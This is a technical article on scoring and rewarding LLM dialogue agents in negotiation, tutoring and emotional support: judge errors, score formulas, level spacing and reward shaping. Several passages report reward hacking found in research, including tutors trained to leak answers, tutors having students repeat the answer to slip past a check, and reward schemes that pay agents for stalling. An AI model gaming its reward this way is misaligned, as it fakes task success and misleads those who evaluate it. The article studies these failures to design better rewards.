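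Splitting the work between two prompts can cause further errors. Suppose the seller asks $22,900 for a car and the buyer answers, "I'll take it for $22,000." This counter-offer sounds like an acceptance, and if the judge treats it as one, the program records a sale at $22,900, a price the buyer never agreed to. If the seller instead accepts the buyer's suggested price without stating the number, the extractor finds no figure in the message.

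The judge's narrow view also makes its mistakes harder to correct. PPDPP's judge rereads the whole conversation each time, so it can catch an acceptance it missed earlier. A judge that is given only the latest two messages might by then have only a discussion of collection times. It also cannot work out what a buyer means by "your first offer". But it has less old haggling to confuse with the current state of the talks.

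Zhu and colleagues print both prompts in their appendix but report no comparison of either model's answers with human labels. They counted deadlocks by hand in the negotiation histories and may have noticed gross errors while doing so, but this count does not give an error rate for acceptances or prices.

### Searching for the word ACCEPT

A program can also look for fixed phrases instead of using a model as a judge. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) did this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, where two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. In the free-text version of the game, the parser required the word ACCEPT on its own line and a division in a set form, such as a number of "units of A".

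In 30 runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the parser found 27 agreements and three failures. The researchers read the three failures in full and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agents had clearly settled on a division of 60 units of A and 40 of B, but nobody had written ACCEPT. In the other, an agent had written ACCEPT, but on the same line as the division. In the third failure, an agent had added ACCEPT to its own counter-proposal and described the division as a "62/38 split", which the parser could not read. Counting the two missed agreements raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%.

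An earlier run with a more faulty parser had given a success rate of only 70%. The parser therefore affects the paper's main comparison, which is with agents that exchanged formal messages and reached agreement in all 30 runs. Formal messages seem to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points if the earlier figure is used, but the difference is only one run with the 97% figure.

The audit covered only the failures, so it could not find any false agreements among the other 27 runs, though these are possible. The sample program printed in the paper takes the agreed division from the message before the acceptance. If an agent makes a new proposal and then writes ACCEPT on a separate line, a program like this could record it as having accepted the other side's last offer. The confused agent in the third failure came close to doing this, and its mistake might have been recorded as a deal if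 its formatting had been neater.

Still, parser errors are easy to diagnose. Reading three transcripts was enough to find the rule that had failed in each, and rerunning the parser on the same text gives the same result. A language model handles varied phrasing much better, but its mistakes can be stranger.

### From an agreement to a payoff

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) used algorithms from game theory to choose a tone or a proposal for language models that trade fruit or schedule meetings. Another model, from Google's PaLM 2 family, read the finished conversation and calculated step by step what each player had gained.

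In one conversation, John offers three kiwis for an apple, and Elroy replies that he would want four. They are still negotiating, so both should get zero. The model writes in its notes that the players have reached no agreement, but then invents a trade in which Elroy gives John six kiwis for four blueberries. It values the blueberries at 1 each, which is what they are worth to John, and calculates that Elroy has lost 2. Elroy values blueberries at 3 each and kiwis at 1, so even the invented trade would have gained him 6. Checking the model's written reasoning for the right verdict would not have caught this error, because the model reached the right verdict but didn't use it to calculate the payoff.

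The researchers also measured such errors on short artificial conversations with known outcomes, 1,000 for each type of ending. The table shows how often the calculated payoff had the wrong sign. After a refusal or an unfinished negotiation, the true payoff is zero, so a wrong sign there means the model counted a gain or loss from a deal that did not exist.

| Task and model | Valid agreement | Refusal | Unfinished talks |
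|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, smaller PaLM 2 | 5% | 63% | 57% |
| Meetings, larger PaLM 2 | 16% | 2% | 18% |
| Fruit, smaller PaLM 2 | 29% | 65% | 43% |
| Fruit, larger PaLM 2 | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The smaller model was very poor at recognising when no deal had been reached. The larger one was much better, although it still had trouble with unfinished negotiations about meetings. Its 2% error rate on fruit trades probably makes it look more reliable than it is, because every unfinished negotiation in the test conversations ended with a reply that began with "No" and asked about a different trade. Elroy's counter-offer contained no such signal. He thanked John for the offer and proposed other terms, as people often do when they haggle.

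Models can find it difficult to read the terms of a deal correctly even when a negotiation clearly ended in one. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) gave models finished negotiations over several items, such as food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and asked how the items were divided and how many points the division was worth. GPT-4 averaged 65.3% on these tasks, although every negotiation had ended in an unambiguous deal and an expert could have scored almost perfectly. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the terms are easier to read when one item is sold at one price.

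Even a single price may have to be calculated. The instalment buyer in the car study proposed $2,000 upfront and $100 a month for two years. The price is 2,000 + 24 × 100 = $4,400, a figure that does not appear in the proposal. Simple rules for extracting numbers can also fail. In a separate auction experiment, Albayaydh and Zhao's program took the first number in each reply as the bid. One of the models tended to number its reasoning steps, and the program recorded these numbers as bids until the researchers corrected it.

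### The sale-to-list ratio

Once the judge has extracted a price, Deng and colleagues convert it into a score for the buyer:

sale-to-list ratio = (deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

The seller's target is the list price, which was $150 for the mattress. The buyer's target was $135, so a deal at $141 gives the buyer a score of (141 − 150) / (135 − 150) = 0.6. The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A deal at $130 scores 1.33, and one at $160 would score −0.67.

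Because the formula has no upper limit, one misread price can have a large effect. If the judge read the $141 as $41, the score would be 7.27 instead of 0.6. In a test set of 188 negotiations, this error would raise the average by 0.035. The same error would matter less for the television, where the two targets are $83 apart instead of $15.

In evaluation, a negotiation without a deal scores 0, the same as one in which the buyer pays full price. A buyer who saves a single dollar on the mattress therefore scores higher than one who walks away. Whether that ranking is right depends on how badly the buyer needs a mattress and what other sellers charge, but the test case doesn't include this information.

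The training score for no deal is less clear. Under the general rule for failed conversations, ten answers of "no deal" would earn −1. But the appendix defines the bargaining reward as the sale-to-list ratio, which the evaluation rule sets to 0 for a failure. If failure scores −1, and leaving aside the small penalty per turn, a buyer would do better to pay any price up to $165 for the mattress than to walk away. If it scores 0, the buyer should refuse any price above $150 and risks little by holding out for a bargain.

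### More money, fewer deals

The score given to a failed negotiation affects which buyer ranks highest. Deng and colleagues report the share of negotiations that ended in a deal and the average ratio with failures counted as 0. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Buyer | Deals out of 188 | Average ratio, no deal = 0 | Average ratio among deals | Average score, no deal = −1 |
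|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, an older dialogue model | 61 | 0.201 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo without a planner | 72 | 0.159 | 0.41 | −0.46 |
| ProCoT with strategy instructions | 104 | 0.306 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| PPDPP before reinforcement learning | 125 | 0.228 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| PPDPP after reinforcement learning | 115 | 0.338 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

When PPDPP's average ratio rose from 0.2280 to 0.3376, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 0.6649 to 0.6117. Among the deals it made, the average ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.55. For the mattress, this would mean paying about $142 instead of about $145. Deng and colleagues expected fewer deals, because a seller is less willing to agree when the buyer pushes harder. The loss was ten deals, about one standard error, so it could also be due to chance. The same trade-off appeared when Deng and colleagues changed the model that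 writes the buyer's messages. Buyers using Vicuna or Llama 2 got better prices than those using ChatGPT but closed fewer deals.

Judging the planner by its deal rate would suggest that training had made it slightly worse. Deng and colleagues therefore use the ratio as their main measure for bargaining, rather than counting every deal as a success. But the ratio also depends on the score given to a negotiation that ends without a deal. ProCoT, a prompting method in which the model analyses the negotiation before it picks a strategy, clearly beats the version of PPDPP without reinforcement learning if that score is 0, but comes out slightly behind if it is −1. PPDPP with reinforcement learning leads in both cases, although the gain from training shrinks from 0.11 to 0.06 when the score is −1.

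The average among deals is no more reliable. DialoGPT has the highest, at 0.62, although as a buyer it failed to reach a deal in two thirds of its negotiations. Perhaps it succeeded only when the seller was unusually generous. After reinforcement learning, PPDPP and ProCoT got practically the same price per deal, so PPDPP's higher overall ratio came from closing eleven more deals.

Human raters also preferred PPDPP's negotiating messages overall, by 27% to 21% against ProCoT without the added strategy instructions and by 62% to 4% against a method based on Fu and colleagues' critic, with the rest ties. They also assessed persuasiveness, coherence and naturalness. Their answers are some evidence that the training did not ruin the conversation, but they do not show whether the judge found the right deals or prices.

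### Deals that should not have happened

Some agreements are worse for one party than no agreement. Zhu and colleagues designed their experiment to produce such cases. They gave each buyer a budget and each seller a wholesale cost, and told both to refuse any deal that broke their limit. The agents negotiated over each product five times, with a different buyer's budget each time, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, no price can satisfy both sides. The only correct outcome is no deal, so a measure that counts every deal as a success would reward the agents for breaking a limit.

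The rates below are shares of all negotiations, including those without a deal:

| Model | As buyer: paid more than the budget | As seller: sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The violations occurred mostly when the budget was tight. No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5 7B sold below cost in nearly 18.5% of its negotiations as a seller. When budgets were generous, some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

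All of these figures depend on the judge and the price extractor. The judge reads a negotiation up to 30 times, often while the seller's price is still above the budget, and one misread refusal is enough to record a forbidden purchase. Even a very low error rate per reading could therefore produce violations in 1% or 2% of negotiations, so the differences among the stronger models may not mean much. The 11.76% for Qwen2.5 7B is harder to explain by judge errors, although a weaker model may also write messages that are easier to misread.

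Deal rates were also a poor guide to the sellers' earnings. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B closed many deals at thin margins, while GPT-4o mini made the highest margin per deal but closed few. GPT-4.1 balanced deal volume and margin, and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

A buyer may get a good price but not the product they wanted. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 people to choose the better of two negotiations in each of 20 pairs. Some pairs differed only in price, while in others the buyer came away with a different product. The researchers built a score from the buyer's saving, the seller's concessions and the similarity between the product bought and the one wanted. The score predicted people's choices with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. Some advantage is unsurprising because the researchers fitted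 the weights to the participants' choices, but product similarity received the largest of the three weights.

Oh and colleagues applied this score to five language models acting as buyers. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the most deals, but its average score was lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a deal in 88.5% of its negotiations and scored 1.26 on average, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal in 80.3% and scored 1.38.

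## Grading progress in levels: tutoring and emotional support

A buyer and a seller either have a deal or they don't, but a student can get half a sentence right, and a patient can feel better and still have the problem. This is why Deng and colleagues use four levels for tutoring and emotional support. In full, the two scales are:

| Number | Tutoring | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | The student made an incorrect translation | The patient feels worse |
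| −0.5 | The student did not try to translate | The patient feels the same |
| 0.5 | The student translated only part of the sentence correctly | The patient feels better |
| 1.0 | The student translated the whole sentence correctly | The patient's issue is solved |

### Wrong answers, silence and half-right sentences

The order of the emotional support levels is hard to dispute. The tutoring order is odder, because a wrong attempt scores below no attempt. Suppose the student has not yet tried to translate anything when the eighth and last turn begins. If the tutor just chats, which is one of the planner's five strategies, the conversation scores −0.5. If the tutor asks for a translation and the student gets it wrong, the score is −1. For a student who will get the sentence either completely right, with probability p, or wrong, asking scores 2p − 1 on average. That beats −0.5 only if p is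 above 25%, so with a weak student the tutor scores higher by not asking. Most teachers would want the attempt, since a mistake at least shows what the student has misunderstood.

The tutoring levels also overlap. A student who gets the cat and the box right but the preposition wrong has translated part of the sentence correctly and has also made an incorrect translation. The prompt gives neither answer priority, although their scores differ by 1.5 on a scale with a range of only 2. If the judge splits its ten answers evenly between them, the average is −0.25.

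He and colleagues defined each level for emotional support in the LDPP prompt. "Solved" includes patients who have realised how to solve their problem, "better" and "worse" compare the patient with the previous turn, and "same" covers everything else. These definitions make the judge's choice clearer but change what the levels mean. A patient who improves a great deal by the sixth turn and then stays that way is rated "the same" at the seventh, for a score of −0.5, even though the conversation helped. The broader definition of "solved" may also be one reason LDPP's higher threshold hardly lowered success rates.

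### How the spacing picks the winner

The gap between the two middle levels is 1.0, twice as wide as either of the others. Getting a silent student to translate half a sentence therefore raises the score twice as much as getting them from half a sentence to a whole one.

The numbers assigned to the levels can decide which tutor scores higher. In an invented example, two tutors have four students each. All of tutor A's students translate part of the sentence. Two of tutor B's students translate all of it, and the other two never try. The table gives each tutor's average score under three sets of numbers that all keep the levels in the same order. The last set uses the 0.1 that He and colleagues gave to "better" in emotional support.

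| Wrong, no attempt, part, whole | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 (PPDPP) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 (equal steps) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −1, −0.5, 0.1, 1 (LDPP's numbers) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Tutor A scores higher with PPDPP's numbers, tutor B scores higher with LDPP's, and the two tie exactly with equal steps, even though the judge's verdicts are the same in all three rows. An ordered scale ranks the levels but doesn't set the distances between them. Those must be chosen on other grounds, such as a teacher's view of how many half-learned sentences are worth one complete one. Deng and colleagues give no reason for the distances they chose.

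Some comparisons hold however the levels are spaced. A third tutor with two complete translations and two partial ones would score higher than both A and B under any spacing, because at least as many of this tutor's students reach each level. If researchers published the share of conversations that end at each level, readers could make these comparisons themselves and apply their own numbers to the ones that depend on spacing.

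### When a level affects training

PPDPP gives the planner a reward of −0.1 for every turn that leaves the conversation unfinished, so a level affects the reward only when the conversation ends. If a student goes from silence to half a sentence in the third turn, the planner gets the same −0.1 as it would if the student had stayed silent. Rewarding such progress as it happens requires a different reward function.

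The lower tutoring levels matter even less than this suggests, because they grade only the conversations that run out of turns, and every success scores exactly 1.0. The trained planner ran out of turns in 18 of the 113 test exercises. In emotional support, the levels also help decide when a conversation ends.

Where zero falls on the scoring scale also matters. Deng and colleagues' training formula subtracts no baseline, so training makes a move more likely if its return is positive and less likely if its return is negative. Suppose a tutoring conversation ends at the eighth turn with part of the sentence correct. The return is 0.5 − 7 × 0.1 = −0.2 counted from the first turn and 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.1 counted from the fourth. Training discourages the tutor's first two moves and encourages the last five. If "part" scored 0.1 instead of 0.5, only the last move would have a positive return.

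### Averages without a threshold

The soft success rate used by He and colleagues is the average of the final scores. It uses the levels more fully because failed dialogues count at whatever score they reached. It can range from −1 to 1, so it is not a proportion, despite its name.

On the charity task, PPDPP had a higher success rate than a small language model without a planner but a lower soft success rate, so its failures must have scored worse. If every success scored about 1, PPDPP's soft success rate of 0.635 and success rate of 74.5% mean that its failures averaged (0.635 − 0.745) / 0.255 = −0.43, close to the level for a potential donor who remains neutral (−0.5). The plain model's failures averaged about 0.14, close to the level for someone who likes the idea but hasn't decided (0.1). PPDPP may have been pushier, winning more donations but putting off the people it didn't persuade,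 so a charity that plans to call again might prefer the plain model.

He and colleagues' results with their two judges, on a larger set of emotional support conversations called ExTES, show how much success rates can vary:

| System | Success rate, older judge | Success rate, newer judge | Soft rate, older judge | Soft rate, newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPP | 90.3% | 86.0% | 0.723 | 0.744 |
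| ChatGPT without a planner | 81.0% | 67.5% | 0.650 | 0.595 |
| Small model fine-tuned on recorded conversations | 62.7% | 30.0% | 0.558 | 0.391 |
| PPDPP | 55.8% | 54.0% | 0.511 | 0.535 |

Switching to the newer judge cut the fine-tuned model's successes by more than half but lowered its soft success rate by only 0.17 on a scale with a range of 2. Presumably many of its conversations scored just above the threshold with the older judge and just below it with the newer one. The ranking still reversed on both measures, with the fine-tuned model ahead of PPDPP under the older judge and behind it under the newer one. The soft rate also depends on the spacing of the levels, which is arbitrary.

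SOTOPIA's judge scores goal completion directly from 0 to 10 instead of choosing a phrase that a lookup table converts to a number. Raters can still space the levels differently. If the buyer who wanted the antique chair for 80 dollars gets it for 85 from a seller who wanted 90, one rater might give the buyer a 5 for meeting halfway and another an 8 for getting the chair. Eleven levels can record finer differences than four, but only if raters use them in the same way.

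### What the levels measure

In tutoring, the judge checks whether a correct Italian sentence appears among the student's lines. Deng and colleagues instruct the tutor not to give the answer away, but the question they give the judge covers only the student's translation, so a student who copies the tutor's sentence can earn the full 1.0. The judge model also has to be good enough at Italian to grade the translation, and two of the three models they tried were not.

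In emotional support, the judge has to decide whether the patient feels better mostly from what the patient says or implies in the transcript. People often thank a therapist out of politeness, so thanks may not mean that the patient feels better.

The scale also leaves out much of what makes support good. He and colleagues noticed that LDPP seldom asked patients for details and often went straight to suggestions, which they thought could raise its success rate but make the experience worse. Their human raters compared it with the fine-tuned model from the table above. On exploring and identifying the problem, the raters preferred the fine-tuned model in 32% of pairs and LDPP in 6%. They still preferred LDPP overall, by 26% to 18%, but this lead is much narrower than the gap between the two models' success rates, 90.3% and 62.7%.

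### Predicting the student's next answer

Progress in tutoring can also be measured by testing whether the student can now solve the problem, without relying on a judge's opinion. Several groups have trained tutors this way since 2025, mostly in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, looked just one reply ahead. They collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation. A model trained on student answers predicted how likely the student was to reply correctly to each message. Its predictions were fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the test conversations. GPT-4o also graded each message on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it withheld the final answer, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The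 researchers averaged the two results and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring messages.

The average predicted chance of a correct reply rose to 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Much of that gain came from asking easier questions. In one exercise, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the cost and profit for half a dozen and asked the student for the total profit, which had a predicted chance of 0.59. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is, which had a predicted chance of 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a tutor that never asked anything hard would also score well on this measure.

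The researchers point out that GPT-4o's message gave away half of the solution. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave the message 10 out of 10. The criterion covered only the final answer. Nearly every tutor met it (97% for the human tutors and 99% for both GPT-4o and the trained model), so it can't do much to shape training.

### Testing the student after the conversation

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured progress at the end of the conversation. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B, and they chose problems that it solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. After up to 16 turns with the tutor, the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation in its context. The share of correct answers, or solve rate, is a finer measure than four levels and has natural units.

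The easiest way to raise it is to tell the student the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore added a judge, Qwen2.5 14B, with one prompt about leaked answers and another about helpfulness. They sampled each prompt twice, and all four verdicts had to accept the conversation:

reward = solve rate, if all four verdicts accept

reward = solve rate − λ, otherwise

With the penalty λ set to 0.75, a tutor that gives the answer away and reaches a 90% solve rate scores 0.15 if the judge detects the leak, while a tutor that gives only hints and reaches 40% scores 0.40. Once λ reaches 1, a conversation in which the judge detects a leak can never score higher than one the judge accepts.

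The table shows how much the solve rate rose on 500 new problems. Gemma 3 27B, a model from a different family, judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

| Tutor, based on Qwen2.5 7B | Rise in solve rate, points | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
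| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdicts only, no solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away in nine conversations out of ten. The tutor trained only on the judge's verdicts rarely leaked the answer, but it helped the student less than the untrained model did. Between these extremes, a higher penalty mostly meant fewer leaks and smaller gains. However, λ = 1.25 did better than λ = 1.0 on both measures, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

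The student was a language model throughout. A model with the answer in its context will usually repeat it, so even a high solve rate doesn't show that the student learned anything.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, try to close this gap by replacing every tutor message with "(hidden)" before the test, so the student has only its own lines to work from. The test is also a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. A student who has memorised that the prime factors of 85,085 add up to 53 still has to work out the sum for 34,034.

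The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

If the student solved the new problem 25% of the time beforehand and 55% afterwards, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. When the student gets worse, the gain is just the drop in the solve rate. A judge also checks that the tutor makes no factual errors and does not hand over the solution, deciding each by a majority of three votes. A conversation that fails either check scores −0.2, regardless of the gain.

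This scale can also give an odd score, as PPDPP's does for a silent student. If the solve rate falls by 30 percentage points after a faultless conversation, the tutor gets −0.3, which is worse than the −0.2 for giving away the answer.

One might expect the new test to make the judge unnecessary, because giving the answer away should no longer help. Macina and colleagues tested this by training a small tutor without each part of the method in turn:

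| Version | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that hand over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the judge's two checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words visible during the test | 0.24 | 13% |

The gains are practically identical. Without the judge, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often, and the student did about as well on the new problem. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. The 13% in the last row is weak evidence for leaving the words visible, because over a quarter of that tutor's turns reached the student empty and so could not leak anything. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once.

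Hiding the tutor's words also leaves a loophole. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it, so the answer appeared in the student's own lines. The check for factual errors now also rejects this.

The trained tutors changed in ways that most teachers would welcome. In the largest model, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, although the reward did not include them. The tutors are prompted to have students show their own attempt first, which is the opposite of what PPDPP's results support in the final turn. However, the same model stopped setting independent work. The benefits of such work appear over several problems, but the reward covers only one.

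### What counts as giving the answer away

Both projects need a judge to detect leaks, but the leak rates they report are very different. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leaks in 29% of conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5 7B, while Macina and colleagues found them in 93% with the same model.

The two studies used different judges and different test conditions, so the gap may have more than one cause. But the second study does define telling broadly. The judge must reject a conversation if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. A question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling because it gives away the key step, though many teachers would call it a hint.

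Leak rates from different studies are therefore not comparable. A change in the rate within one study is more informative, but a tutor can learn during training to leak in ways its judge doesn't recognise. Both groups partly guarded against this by using a different model as the judge in testing.

### Do teachers agree with the judges?

Some researchers have judges grade the teaching itself. In *PEARL* (2026), a judge reads a whole tutoring conversation and scores it on eight criteria, and the scores are used as a training reward. The criteria include accuracy, Socratic guidance, emotional support and whether the tutor gives away answers. The quality of such a reward depends on how well the judge's scores match those of teachers.

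The results are mixed. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutors that also work with images, a judge with a detailed rubric reached a correlation of 0.725 with human experts, clearly better than a judge without the rubric. The correlation between two judge models was above 0.98, so they seem to share most of their disagreements with the experts, and adding the second judge would hardly help.

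Agreement also depends on the quality being scored. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model's scores for tutoring messages with those of eight experienced tutors. The rank correlation was 0.787 for how caring a message was but 0.541 for how useful it was. Usefulness is closer to what a progress scale should measure, and is probably harder to judge from a message's wording.

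Scarlatos and colleagues found far less agreement. Two university students rated 50 sets of tutor messages using the same criteria as GPT-4o, and their overall scores correlated at only 0.15. GPT-4o's correlation with them averaged 0.27. Agreement on which message would most likely lead to a correct reply was close to zero. These estimates are rough because there were only two raters, but if people can't agree on a score, there is no clear standard for evaluating the judge.

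Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge grading AI-made learning activities gave every system close to full marks on several criteria. The largest difference between systems was under 7% of the scale, although expert teachers saw clearer differences in quality.

### Levels or a simple yes or no

The main argument for levels is that they can guide training before the agent has any successes. One of the prompting methods that He and colleagues tested persuaded only 4.5% of potential donors. If an agent that weak trained on groups of four attempts with a yes-or-no reward, about 83% of the groups would contain no success, and the agent would learn nothing from them. With levels, an attempt that made the donor more willing to give would still score higher than one that ended in a refusal.

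That advantage shrinks when successes are common. PPDPP's tutor already succeeded in 80% of exercises before reinforcement learning, so a yes-or-no score would have been informative most of the time. Deng and colleagues varied the number of samples but not the levels, so their results do not show how much the partial credit contributed.

A person can also check a level such as "the patient feels better" against the transcript and disagree with it, which is much harder with a score of 0.55. The higher correlation in *MMTutorBench* suggests that written criteria help the judge too.

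However, four levels have three boundaries, while a yes or no has one, and judges and people may draw each boundary differently. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example from outside dialogue. Its judges checked research plans against a list of criteria and were stricter than human experts, probably because the judges and experts treated partly met criteria differently. Every verdict was a yes or no, so yes-or-no verdicts can be vague too. But "part of the sentence" and "feels better" are partly met criteria by definition. PPDPP scores both at 0.5, just above the largest gap in its scale, so a judge that confuses either with the level below changes the score by a full point.

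## Rewarding single turns instead of whole dialogues

PPDPP uses the levels as a reward only when a conversation ends, so one verdict covers up to eight turns. Suppose the therapist asks a question in the third turn that helps the patient see a solution, then gives advice in the fifth that annoys them, and the judge declares the problem solved at the eighth, for a score of 1.0. With a penalty of 0.1 per unfinished turn, the return is 1.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 from the third turn and 1.0 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 from the fifth. Training therefore encourages the annoying advice more than the useful question, only because the advice came later.

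Rewarding only whole dialogues creates a credit assignment problem. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that learning from final outcomes alone takes far too many conversations, because a single utterance is only weakly related to the result. A misleading claim can help to secure a better price in a negotiation, whereas a correct answer in mathematics usually requires correct steps.

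### Three ways to pay for progress

If the judge gives a level Lₜ after every turn, a designer can reward the agent only for the final level, for the current level at every turn (rₜ = Lₜ), or for the change in level (rₜ = Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁). The table compares these options using PPDPP's numbers for emotional support. The patient starts at "same" (−0.5), and the conversation ends when the problem is solved or after eight turns.

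| Reward | Solved in the first turn | Six turns at "better", then solved | Eight turns at "better", never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Level at every turn | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Change in level | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Final level, minus 0.1 per unfinished turn | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Change in level, minus 0.1 per unfinished turn | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Rewarding the level at every turn encourages stalling. A therapist who never solves the problem receives four times the reward of one who solves it immediately. The highest total reward, 4.5, comes from keeping the patient at "better" for seven turns and solving the problem in the eighth. A penalty of 0.1 per turn doesn't help, because each extra turn at "better" still adds 0.4. The penalty would have to exceed 0.5 to discourage stalling.

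Rewarding changes in the patient's state removes this incentive, since a turn that leaves the patient at "better" earns nothing. Both routes to "solved" then total 1.5, so the small penalty per turn makes the faster one score higher. Setbacks must also be penalized. Otherwise, the agent could repeatedly upset the patient and comfort them again, earning 1.0 each time it moved them from "same" back to "better".

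### Potential-based shaping

This problem appeared in an early reinforcement-learning experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few positions in a row. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gets a bonus of 3 for a step towards the goal. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal, which is worth 100. If a step back also loses the 3-point bonus, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus.

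Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a dialogue, the state is the conversation so far, and its potential can be the judge's level. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses telescope, which means that the intermediate terms cancel:

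[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ·Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The remaining condition is that every final state has a potential of 0, whether the conversation succeeded or ran out of turns. The sum is then −Φ(start). The agent cannot change where it starts, so every possible conversation gains or loses the same amount.

The proof that the best policy stays the same uses Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

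Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ·max Q\*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for an agent whose reward is r + F. Adding F lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues showed that no other form of bonus preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

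In the emotional-support example, suppose the reward is 1.0 for solving the problem, with a penalty of 0.1 for each unfinished turn. Without shaping, the fast route is worth 1.0 and the slow route 0.4. Using the level as the potential adds 0.5 to both, because the patient starts at −0.5. On the slow route, the first turn gets a bonus of 1.0, the next five get none, and the last loses 0.5 because the potential drops from 0.5 to 0.

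On that last turn, the reward of 1.0 and the bonus of −0.5 add up to 0.5, which is the change from "better" to "solved". Rewarding each change in level is therefore the same as rewarding the final level and adding a potential-based bonus. A designer who rewards every change and then adds the full final reward counts the final level twice. Ending at "solved" instead of "better" is then worth 1.0 more rather than 0.5, so the agent should accept up to ten extra turns to get there instead of five.

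Shaping helps less with assigning credit than one might expect. It changes the return from any turn onwards by −Φ(s), so in policy-gradient training the bonus works like the baseline b. It can reduce the noise in the updates but doesn't change their average. Suppose the bad advice in the fifth turn took the patient from "better" to "worse" before the later recovery. Ignoring the per-turn penalties, shaping lowers the return from the fifth turn from 1.0 to 0.5 and raises the return from the next turn from 1.0 to 2.0, so the bad advice still has a positive return. To discourage it directly, training has to use the reward for that turn alone, which is −1.5, but then the guarantee no longer holds. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will avoid a painful question even if the answer would help the patient later.

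### A difference of two noisy readings

All of this assumes that the judge reads each level correctly. If each reading has a random error with variance σ², and the errors are independent, the change in level has twice the variance of one reading:

Var(after − before) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

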